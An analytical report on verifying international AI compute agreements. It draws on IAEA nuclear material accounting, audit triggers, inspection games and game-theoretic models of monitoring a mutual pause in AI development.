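A verifier can account only for the sites it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the amount of compute needed to violate an AI treaty shrinks, the search for hidden sites would be the first part of the treaty to fail. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10^24 operations in three days, 10^25 in a month and 10^26 in about ten months.

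Better accounting at declared sites would not reveal chips at undeclared ones, and public information leaves large gaps. Epoch AI has located the facilities that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It looked only for large sites, so a government with satellites, tax records and intelligence agencies should do better. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. If 1% of the 20.2 million chips were in undeclared sites and performed as well as H100s, they could carry out 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year at 40% utilisation, twice as many as the whole example site.

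An operator could also split a violation between known and unknown sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests applying a lower limit to each, such as half the overall limit. If the treaty's limit were 10^26, the verifier at the example site would have to rule out a hidden run of 5 × 10^25, and the accounting error would have to stay below 1.2% instead of 2.4%.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Training can increasingly be spread across many unremarkable sites, whereas only a few companies supply advanced chips and the equipment to make them. ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the memory those processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need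 to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. That search would have to find the chips already sold, including those whose owners are unknown.

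## How nuclear inspectors deal with measurement error

Nuclear inspectors have reconciled accounts in a similar way for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. Its inspectors compare the amount of material in a plant's records with the amount measured there. At large plants the measurements are too imprecise to show whether any is missing, so the IAEA also uses cameras, seals and several kinds of inspection.

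### Material unaccounted for

A plant's operator measures the nuclear material that enters and leaves each part of the plant, and takes stock at the end of each accounting period, typically a year. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between the stock on the books and the stock that the operator finds:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

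Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If the operator finds only 385 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 15 kg.

If a plant handles only fuel assemblies or sealed containers, inspectors can count them one by one, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result means somebody has to look for a mistake. At plants that handle liquids or powders, the operator has to calculate the amount of plutonium from volumes, weights and laboratory samples, and can often only estimate how much has stuck to pipes and filters. The IAEA therefore expects some MUF at these plants even when nothing is missing.

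To judge whether 15 kg is suspicious, inspectors need the standard error of MUF, which combines the errors of the four terms. Say the operator knows receipts and shipments to within 0.7% and each stock to within 3%. The errors are then 56, 55, 9 and 12 kg, and if they are independent, the standard error is

√(56² + 55² + 9² + 12²) = 80 kg.

A MUF of 15 kg is therefore unremarkable. The 80 kg is 1% of the plutonium received, the same error the IAEA expects at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. The IAEA's expected errors, which it based on operating experience in the 1970s, range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for separate waste stores.

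### The difficulty with a large plant

The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount someone might need to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japanese Waste and MOX Shipments From Europe*. If 1% of that fuel is plutonium, the plant would handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials* gives the same figure. A 1% error in measuring that plutonium would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

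These are design figures, and Japan recovered no plutonium by reprocessing in 2025, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. The true share of plutonium in the fuel may also be a little lower. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that Japan's older plant at Tokai extracted 6.9 tonnes from 1,003 tonnes of fuel. That is about 0.7%. At that rate, Rokkasho would extract 5.5 tonnes a year with an error of 55 kg, still about seven significant quantities.

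In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA gives two detection probabilities for planning its accounting checks, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). It says it usually sets the false alarm rate at 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a medium detection probability of 50% and gives 1% as an example of a false alarm rate.

With a standard error of 80 kg and a false alarm rate of 5%, inspectors would raise an alarm only if the material unaccounted for exceeded 132 kg. If 8 kg went missing, the chance of an alarm would be 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. For a 90% chance of detection, the loss would have to be 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities of 8 kg each. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would have to be 289 kg. For inspectors to detect a loss of 8 kg with 90% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, the operator would have to reduce the standard error to 2.7 kg. That is 0.034% of the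 plutonium handled, about a thirtieth of the expected 1%.

A small plant doesn't have this problem. If it handled 100 kg of plutonium a year with the same 1% error, the standard error would be 1 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would be obvious.

### Shorter accounting periods

Closing the accounts more often reduces the amount of plutonium in each balance, and therefore the error. It also alerts inspectors to a loss sooner. According to *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel*, the IAEA estimates that a state could turn pure plutonium compounds into weapon components in one to three weeks, and it aims to detect a loss of unirradiated plutonium within a month. With an annual balance, inspectors could detect the loss most of a year too late.

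The table shows the chance of an alarm if 8 kg of plutonium disappeared all at once from a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year. It assumes an error of 1% of the amount handled in each period, and alarm margins that give an honest operator a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole year.

| Accounts closed | Plutonium handled per period | Standard error | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% |
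| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 8% |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 98% |

Monthly accounts help surprisingly little, because twelve tests a year need a wider margin than one to keep false alarms equally rare. Weekly accounts look excellent, but only because the table leaves out errors in measuring the stock. If the plant holds 400 kg and the operator can measure it only to within 3%, each stocktaking has an error of 12 kg. With independent errors in the opening and closing stock, the weekly standard error would be at least 17 kg, and the advantage would disappear. (An error that stays the same from week to week does less harm, because it affects both stocks equally and cancels.)

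The IAEA's version of frequent accounting, "near real time accountancy", therefore requires the operator to give inspectors detailed records almost as soon as it makes them. Where the operator can't measure the material inside a piece of equipment, it has to provide an estimate with a stated uncertainty.

Frequent accounts are also less effective against a slow loss. A loss of 8 kg spread over a year is 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error in the table. Inspectors therefore also add up MUF over successive periods. If the weekly errors were independent, the error of the yearly sum would be 11 kg and the chance of an alarm would be 18%. If the errors all came from one badly calibrated instrument, the error of the sum would be 80 kg again, no matter how often the operator closed the accounts.

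### Seals, cameras and independent measurements

Seals and cameras can show that material hasn't moved since it was last measured. Inspectors who find a seal intact on a store don't need to measure its contents again, so the store adds no new error to the balance. Cameras can also help show that no material leaves a plant by a route without a measuring point. The IAEA has reported about 24,800 installed seals, and 1,314 facilities and other locations under safeguards. It treats seals and cameras as complements to accounting, since inspectors can't tell from a broken seal how much material is missing, or whether any is.

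Inspectors also check the operator's figures with their own measurements. They count items, weigh some of them and measure the neutrons that the material emits, as Nuclear Engineering International describes, and they take samples for laboratory analysis. The number of items they choose comes from the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, D is the number that would have to be false for a significant quantity to be missing, and β is the acceptable chance of choosing none of the false ones. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers that should each hold 2 kg of plutonium. At least four would have to be empty for 8 kg to be missing. For a 90% chance of choosing at least one of the four, inspectors have to check 438 containers. A 50% chance requires 160 and a 20% chance only 55. The IAEA can combine quick measurements of many containers, which would reveal an empty one,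 with precise measurements of a few, because only a precise measurement would reveal that a container was slightly short.

Random timing helps when the evidence of a violation doesn't last. Inspectors who visit on 12 random days a year have a 28% chance of arriving at least once while the evidence is present if it lasts ten days, and an 88% chance if it lasts sixty. Many states have also signed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors short-notice access to suspect sites and more authority to look for undeclared activities, as the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* explains.

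### The discrepancy at Tokai

The reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how these methods work together and how long they can take. By September 2002, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium in the fuel it had received since 1977 than the power stations reported sending. The difference amounted to almost 26 significant quantities, but it was not part of the plant's own MUF because it was between sender and receiver.

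The power stations had calculated the plutonium in their fuel with a computer model of the reactor, whereas the plant measured it in a tank after dissolving the fuel. A working group of the Japanese government, the IAEA and the operator went through the possible causes. Japan's science ministry published the results in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003):

| Cause | Plutonium |
|---|---|
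| Residue that went into liquid waste without passing through the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay before measurement | 29 kg |
| Plutonium stuck to discarded pieces of fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977, but it did not agree with Japan to take random samples from the tanks of liquid waste until 1996. The results, which it passed on in 1998, differed from the operator's figures, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. Japan settled the corrected accounts in April 2003, and the ministry conceded that the correction should not have taken so long.

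The remaining 59 kg is about 0.9% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. The ministry considered this reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, and the IAEA agreed. The IAEA also concluded that nobody had diverted any plutonium, but it relied on seals, cameras and inspections as well as the accounts. The accounts alone could not have ruled out a loss of several significant quantities.

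The inspectors found the plutonium behind the largest part of the discrepancy by looking outside the measuring tank. It had never gone through the tank, so better instruments there would not have explained that part.

A separate fuel factory at Tokai had a similar problem. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that in 1994 a campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, asked the US State Department to seek the factory's closure because 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The plutonium had built up inside glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle it. Officials had known of the problem since 1988, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. The IAEA replied that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing, and the British government accepted this, according to Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament. Smaller discrepancies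 continued. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* lists 11.8 kg as unaccounted for in one entry, mostly from material stuck in glove boxes.

### Whether the IAEA can meet its goals

Some critics conclude that the IAEA cannot safeguard large plants adequately. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas at Austin argued in *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) that inspectors still could not confidently detect the loss of many bombs' worth of material in time. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that states should forbid large plutonium plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurances. It cites a 1990 analysis by the physicist Marvin Miller, who found that the IAEA could not meet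 its detection goals at such plants.

The goals may be too lenient. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the significant quantity for plutonium should be about 1 kg, an eighth of its current value. The error at a plant like Rokkasho would then be eighty significant quantities instead of ten.

The IAEA doesn't claim that accounting is enough. It acknowledges in its glossary that material unaccounted for (MUF) is unlikely to reveal a loss when throughput is very large, and that absolute assurance is impossible. It aims for credible assurance, and hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states from diverting material. It accepted its 1977 detection goals as provisional guidelines, not requirements. In a document on safeguards for whole states, the IAEA (2014) said that accounting and its verification in the field would "remain at the core" of its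 work, but it also considers a state's other nuclear activities and capabilities.

The critics' arithmetic is correct. The disagreement is over how much the other measures add, which is hard to settle because the detection probability of a camera or a surprise visit is harder to calculate than that of a material balance. At Tokai, the other measures made the IAEA's conclusion credible, but the IAEA still took a long time to reach it.

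### How far the comparison with compute goes

Compute accounting has the same difficulty. At the data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error in the year's total is an eighth of a 10^26 FLOP training run, which a verifier could tolerate. But the same error is more than twelve times the 10^24 FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, slightly worse than the ratio of ten at the plutonium plant. Whether a verifier can rely on accounting therefore depends as much on the limit negotiators choose as on how accurate the meters are.

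Chips are like fuel assemblies, in that inspectors can count them and expect no discrepancy. Computing operations are more like the liquids and powders, except that they leave no stock to weigh afterwards. Unused plutonium is still in the store at the end of the year, and inspectors at Tokai could sample waste that had been in the tanks for years. An unused chip-hour is lost, and a chip that ran all month may look the same as one that sat idle. A verifier who doubts last year's figures can therefore check them only against records made at the time, so seals, meters and traffic recorders need to be in place before the work starts.

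Every measurement of plutonium has some error, but the figures for declared computing work could have almost none. A hash either matches or doesn't, and with suitable software a verifier can repeat a training step and get exactly the same result. The other side of the balance, the total work the chips performed, would still depend on meters or on secure counters that nobody has built yet.

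## Deciding when an uncertain reading should trigger an audit

Meter readings are rarely conclusive, and a verifier can carry out only a few thorough audits, so it needs a rule, set in advance, for which readings trigger one. Nuclear inspectors set such a rule when they choose a false alarm rate. But that rate alone doesn't show whether the rule deters anyone, because deterrence also depends on what an operator could gain by cheating and what it would lose if the verifier confirmed the violation.

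### A trigger and a penalty

Suppose that whenever a meter reading exceeds the declaration by more than a set margin, called the trigger, the verifier pays for an audit that reveals how much compute the operator really used. The operator pays a penalty F only if the audit confirms a violation. If cheating is worth G to the operator, and the verifier has a chance P of confirming it, the operator does better by complying when

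P × F > G.

If a violation would gain $10 million and the penalty is $50 million, the chance of confirming the violation must exceed 20% for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who treated crime as a choice made by weighing the expected gain against the expected punishment.

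If a reading more than 15% above the declaration triggers an audit and the meter has a standard error of 10%, an honest operator faces an audit only when the error exceeds 1.5 standard errors, which happens 6.7% of the time. An operator that exceeded its declaration by 30% is flagged unless the error is below −15%, so the meter catches 93.3% of such overruns. It catches a 10% overrun only when the error is at least +5%, which happens 30.9% of the time. The table compares this meter with others.

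| Standard error | Trigger | Share of honest operators flagged | Share of 10% overruns flagged | Share of 30% overruns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 93.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 22.7% | 40.1% | 77.3% |
| 20% | 30% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 15% | Almost none | Almost none | Almost all |

Doubling the standard error raises the number of unnecessary audits among 1,000 honest operators from 67 to 227, and the meter also misses more of the large overruns. It catches more of the small ones, but only because it flags operators more often overall. Raising the trigger to 30% brings the unnecessary audits back down to 67, but the meter then misses half the large overruns.

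Even with the better meter, most audits will find no violation if violations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 operators overran by 30%, the meter would flag 19 of them and about 65 of the 980 honest ones. Nearly four in five audited operators would then be innocent, so the penalty has to wait for the audit.

The same figures help to set the trigger. An honest operator and one that overran by 30% are equally likely to produce a reading exactly 15% above the declaration, because it lies halfway between the readings expected from each. Such a reading leaves the chance of a violation at 2%, so an audit is worth its cost only if catching a violation is worth at least 50 times as much. The operator that overran is about 20 times as likely as the honest one to produce a reading 25% above the declaration. That reading raises the chance of a violation to 29%, and an audit is then worthwhile if catching a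 violation is worth at least about three and a half times its cost.

Small overruns are much harder to deter. If the gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the overrun, a penalty of about 1.1 times the gain is enough to deter a 30% overrun. A 10% overrun requires a penalty of 3.2 times the gain, and a very small one requires about 15 times.

A more accurate meter can make matters worse if the verifier keeps the same trigger. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, found that an employer with better information may get more shirking when pay drops sharply once observed shirking passes a critical level. The last row of the table shows why. With a standard error of 1%, an operator can overrun by 10% and be almost certain that the reading will stay below the trigger, whereas the less accurate meters would have flagged that overrun a third of the time or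 more. The verifier should therefore lower the trigger as the meter improves. With the trigger at 1.5%, the better meter would flag the same 6.7% of honest operators and practically every overrun of 10%.

### When meters and audits reinforce each other

The model has assumed that audits always reveal the truth. Real ones may not, so let p be the chance that the meter flags a violation and q the chance that an audit then confirms it. If audits only ever follow alarms, the chance of confirmation is

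P = p × q.

Meters and audits then make each other more valuable. If better audits raise q from 50% to 90%, the chance of confirming a 10% overrun, which the meter flags 30.9% of the time, rises by 12 percentage points. The chance of confirming a 30% overrun, which the meter flags 93.3% of the time, rises by 37 points. A verifier with excellent audits but a poor meter would rarely send its auditors where an overrun had occurred.

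The relation changes if the verifier also audits operators at random, whatever the meter shows. Let r be the chance of a random audit, and suppose again that every audit reveals the truth. The violation escapes only if the meter fails to flag it and the random draw misses it too, so

P = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r).

Random audits of 20% of operators raise the chance of catching a 10% overrun from 31% to 45%, but the chance of catching a 30% overrun only from 93% to 95%. Meters and audits are substitutes here, because a better meter leaves fewer overruns for random audits to catch.

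In recent economic theory, monitoring can either direct audits or be replaced by them. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models someone who relies on an auditor's report and can check it further, guided by a private signal. A more informative signal leads them to check more when things are bad and less when things are fine, which makes better use of each check. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) models a regulator choosing between noisy monitoring and credible audits. Audits replace the monitoring if they are cheap enough but not if they are too expensive. Audits of large training runs are expensive for now because they need trusted clusters and inspectors, so the main use of a meter is to direct them. If secure counters or automated re-execution made audits cheap, a verifier might reasonably spend less on meters.

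### Why some audits should be random

Audits that only follow alarms work poorly when a prohibited workload gives the same reading as a permitted one. The meter then flags the violator no more often than it flags an honest operator, however large the violation. With the 15% trigger and a standard error of 10%, both are flagged 6.7% of the time. This is well below the 20% needed to deter an operator that could gain $10 million and faces a penalty of $50 million.

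Random audits can make up the difference. If the verifier also audits 14.3% of operators at random, the chance of catching the ambiguous violation becomes

1 − (1 − 0.067) × (1 − 0.143) = 20%.

Honest operators face the same 20% chance of being audited, so the verifier has to carry out about 200 audits for every 1,000 honest operators instead of 67. With a penalty of $100 million, a 10% chance would be enough, and the verifier would need 100 audits.

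Random audits can also find violations that the meter misses. A verifier that audits only flagged operators will find only the kinds of violation its meter can detect, and may conclude that there are no others. If 143 randomly chosen operators all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of operators are in violation, by the same arithmetic as for inspecting chips.

The draws need not give every operator the same chance of an audit. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) cites an arms control analysis in which inspectors should concentrate their effort where violations are most profitable, even though violators concentrate there too. For compute, this means auditing the largest sites more often, since operators could hide the largest runs there.

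### What the theory of costly verification adds

Economists have studied when to pay for an audit since the 1970s. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), a firm raises money from an investor, and only the firm knows how much profit it later makes. The investor can learn the figure only by paying for an audit. If the payment without an audit varied with the profit the firm reported, the firm would always report the profit that required the lowest payment. So the payment without an audit has to be a fixed sum, and an audit must follow whenever the firm claims that it can't pay that sum. The result looks like ordinary debt. A firm that owes $100 and pays $100 needs no audit, while one that pays less goes through bankruptcy, which establishes how much it has.

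A compute threshold has the same structure. An operator that declares more than 10^25 operations accepts the duties that follow and has little to gain by overstating its use, so the false declarations worth looking for are from operators that declare less. Townsend's basic contract requires checking every low claim, which would be far too expensive if hundreds of developers declared themselves below the threshold. But he also shows that checking at random can leave both sides better off. Like the simple model, his analysis assumes that a check never errs.

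Deciding whether to audit after seeing a meter reading resembles the problem of an employer who sees some result of an employee's work before deciding whether to investigate. Baiman and Demski (1980), in *Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, studied the choice of an "investigation region", the set of results that lead to a closer look. Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, found that in a variety of settings the best policy uses a single cut-off and no randomness, so the employer investigates if output falls below a critical level and otherwise doesn't.

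Dye's result supports a fixed trigger, but a trigger is useful only if the reading carries information about the behaviour in question. If permitted and prohibited work produce the same reading, a trigger would identify violators no better than random selection would, and operators could predict the audits more easily. A verifier therefore has reason to use a trigger for overruns that the meter can measure and random audits for violations that it can't.

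The verifier can also vary how thorough an audit is. *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* models an employer who chooses how thoroughly to investigate, and finds that the effort should fall as the observed result improves. A verifier might ask for records when a reading is 16% above the declaration, and re-execute part of the work and inspect chips when it is 40% above. Young (1986), in *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, argued for "two-tailed" investigations, which look into unusually good results as well as bad ones. A reading far below the declaration is also worth questioning, since some of the declared work may not have taken place, or the meter may have failed.

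### Heavier penalties and the temptation to stop auditing

The analysis so far assumes that the verifier always follows its rule. In an inspection game, the verifier audits only when that is in its own interest, and the operator knows this. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses its actions at random, with particular probabilities.

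Suppose that an audit costs the verifier $2 million and that catching a violation is worth $20 million to it. The operator again stands to gain $10 million or lose $50 million. If the verifier always audited, the operator would comply and the audits would be wasted. If it never audited, the operator would cheat. Neither can be a stable outcome, so each side must be indifferent between its two choices:

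audit rate × 50 = 10, so the verifier audits 20% of the time;

cheating rate × 20 = 2, so the operator cheats 10% of the time.

If the penalty doubles to $100 million, the audit rate falls to 10%, but the operator still cheats 10% of the time, because its penalty doesn't appear in the second equation. Agarwal and colleagues also derive the result that a heavier penalty reduces auditing but not cheating, for a game between two AI models in training. One model solves problems, and the other decides whether to audit the answers.

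The result depends on what the verifier gains from a successful audit. Avenhaus applies the game to ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport, who keep the fines they collect. In his equilibrium, the share of passengers they check equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who ride without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% ride without paying. Doubling the fine halves both figures, because inspectors collect more from each offender they catch.

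If a compute regulator kept the fines it collected, its income would depend on continuing violations. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, explain that outsiders who see only the number of offenders caught can't tell whether a regulator is monitoring intensively. A regulator that audits 10% of operators when 40 are cheating catches four on average, the same number as if it audited 40% when ten were cheating. If it prefers less work, it will choose to audit 10%. Another version of the paper, *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, adds that a higher expected punishment can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring that an enforcer can be relied on to carry out. It would therefore help to judge a compute verifier by the number and quality of its audits as well as by the number of violations it finds.

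If every operator complies, the verifier is tempted to stop auditing, because each audit costs money and either finds nothing or wrongly embarrasses an honest operator. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) describes earlier research in which repeated failure to detect anything eventually makes further investment in monitoring unattractive. A run of clean results could mean that operators are deterred or that the monitoring is missing violations. Staging known violations, as Kimpson did with his monitor, can help a verifier tell which.

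Avenhaus shows that, in theory, an inspector can get a state to comply by publicly binding itself to a false alarm rate that makes detection likely enough. In his model of arms control, a state gains d from an undetected violation, loses b from a detected one, and gets zero from complying. It complies if the chance of detection exceeds d/(b + d), which is 25% when b is three times d. False alarms make complying less attractive because they also hurt honest states. If the state loses d from each one, a false alarm rate of 6.7% raises the required chance of detection to 26.7%. The commitment must be binding because full compliance can't last if the inspector is free to skip verification, since verifying a state that always complies brings only false alarms.

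*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this role of the inspector "leadership". *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter from a book by Avenhaus and Canty, points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms. The inspector should therefore announce the lowest false alarm rate that still deters. With a standard error of 10% and a sanction three times the gain, a trigger of about 16% is enough to deter an overrun of 10%, and it flags about 5% of honest operators. To deter an overrun of 30%, the trigger could be as high as about 37%, which almost no honest operator would reach. A verifier who cares only about large overruns can deter them with very few audits, even though it would catch only about a quarter of those that occurred.

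However, the announcement has to be credible. A law or treaty could fix a minimum number of audits and a budget for them, and a public lottery could choose which operators to audit. These arrangements look wasteful in quiet years, but without them the verifier would be tempted to stop auditing in those years.

Predictable audits may be easier to evade. In Munich, inspectors checked passengers at roughly the rate Avenhaus's formula recommends, but fines covered only about half the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them.

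### Detection in time to respond

A regulator that can impose large fines can often wait to inspect. In another of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of the year always reveals a violation. If the sanction is greater than the gain from cheating all year, the operator complies without any interim inspections, which would only add false alarms. But no court can fine a rival state. The main sanction may be that the other side stops complying too, which works only if it discovers the violation before the violator has gained a decisive advantage.

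*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring this takes. In its game, two countries pause the development of advanced AI, and the follower is six months behind the leader. Either could secretly resume, and the other would resume too if it found out in time. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both stay paused, 3.2 if it alone resumes, 1.0 if both resume and 0.6 if only the other resumes. These payoffs combine the value of avoiding a catastrophe, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of development.

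A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2, unless the other catches it in time, in which case it ends up in the race and gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is P, secretly resuming is worth 3.2 − 2.2P on average. Cooperation is worth 2.5, so the two are equal when P is 0.7/2.2, and a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter.

Monitoring produces findings at random moments, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one finding within a response time of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and it reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. Gan treats 0.383 as a measure of temptation, so the first condition is

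m ≥ temptation / response time.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Monitoring must therefore produce at least 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

The second condition is that neither country may lose more from monitoring than it gains from cooperating. That gain is 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing. Gan sets each country's loss from monitoring at 27 times m, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response time is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

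The response time shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme has more compute the later it starts. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months one year into the pause and to 5.7 months at two years. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on enough monitoring to deter a secret programme would cost more than cooperation is worth.

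That date is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement to begin at the original monitoring cost. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to them.

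A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable for a government that calculates as the game assumes, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings a month, which is six times as much monitoring, and would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperation. Even if monitoring used up the whole gain, the chance of detection would reach only 49%. Gan's result is encouraging for a state that trusts its rival to be rational and agrees with Gan about the rival's payoffs, but it gives little reassurance to a state that wants to be sure that no violation succeeds.

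Gan says the payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The example fixes the leader's window for a secret advance at 12 months. If that window shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4. A temporary lead is also decisive in the game, although in the same scenario the original leader would still reach the final stage first. The threat to resume may not be credible either. With the much higher risk of catastrophe in the scenario Gan draws on, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower, and cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

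Gan assumes that every finding is true and leaves false findings to future work. For a verifier with noisy meters, this is the most important assumption, and the example shows how much it could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an honest country is falsely accused and the pause then collapses into a race. The value of cooperation falls from 2.5 to 2.35. This makes cheating more tempting and leaves less to spend on monitoring, which together raise the minimum response time from 6.9 to about 9.8 months. Cooperation would then end around month 8 instead of month 18.9. Greater sensitivity could therefore shorten an agreement if it produces many more false findings.

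### From an alarm to a response

Rivals will regularly face false alarms. If a fully compliant state has ten monitored data centres, each read once a month with a 6.7% false alarm rate, it will set off about eight false alarms a year on average. The other side can't treat each one as a violation, but it can't ignore them all either, because a violator would then describe every alarm as a technical fault.

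*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a series of increasingly burdensome steps for such cases. The verifier first asks for clarification. Arms control treaties have used permanent consultative commissions for this, in which experts from both sides deal with unclear events promptly and, ideally, without publicity. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the verifier investigates the site or organisation more intensively, for instance by sampling chips, pieces of work or staff to interview at a higher rate. The next step is to ask for access that the agreement doesn't normally allow, such as more detailed test results or, as a last resort, direct inspection of code. The step after that is to pause the suspect clusters temporarily.

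If a reading is 20% above the declaration, the operator might explain the excess by showing that the run recomputed intermediate results, which the verifier can check by repeating a few segments. The verifier can also wait for a second reading. If errors in successive periods are independent, an honest operator exceeds the 15% trigger twice in a row only 0.4% of the time, whereas one that overruns by 30% in both periods does so 87% of the time. The verifier has to examine the work itself to deal with bias or ambiguity.

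All of this takes time, and delay can end cooperation between rivals sooner. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between a finding and the response brings the end of cooperation forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. A slow investigation would have a similar effect. An agreement should therefore set a deadline for each step and specify what happens if the operator misses one. A trial period of monitoring before the agreement takes effect would also help both sides learn how many alarms are normal and what usually causes them.

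*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests partial penalties for unresolved findings, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from many small, unclear ones. The concern is reasonable, but such penalties also fall on honest operators, which makes complying less attractive, as false alarms do in Avenhaus's model. It seems better to penalise a refusal to cooperate with an investigation. An honest operator can avoid that penalty whatever its meter shows, provided the agreement limits what investigators may demand.

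Confirming a violation doesn't establish who was responsible. It could be a cloud company or its customer, and a company may have acted with or without its government's knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using reporting duties to find out. A cloud company or host government is better placed than a foreign verifier to notice a violation on its own chips or territory. If it reports one promptly, suspicion falls on the party it reports. If it stays silent, the verifier may infer that it was involved. This inference is weaker when the violation was hard to notice, because a cloud company that was only negligent would also have reported nothing.

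How the other side should then respond remains largely unsettled. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis once a violation is detected and leave open what response would deter one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives options that include sanctions, export controls, ending the other side's own compliance and, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks. Most of these would also hurt the state that used them, so a violator may doubt that it would act. In the model, the operator is deterred by the penalty it expects to suffer after an audit confirms the violation, which may be much smaller than the penalty written into the agreement.
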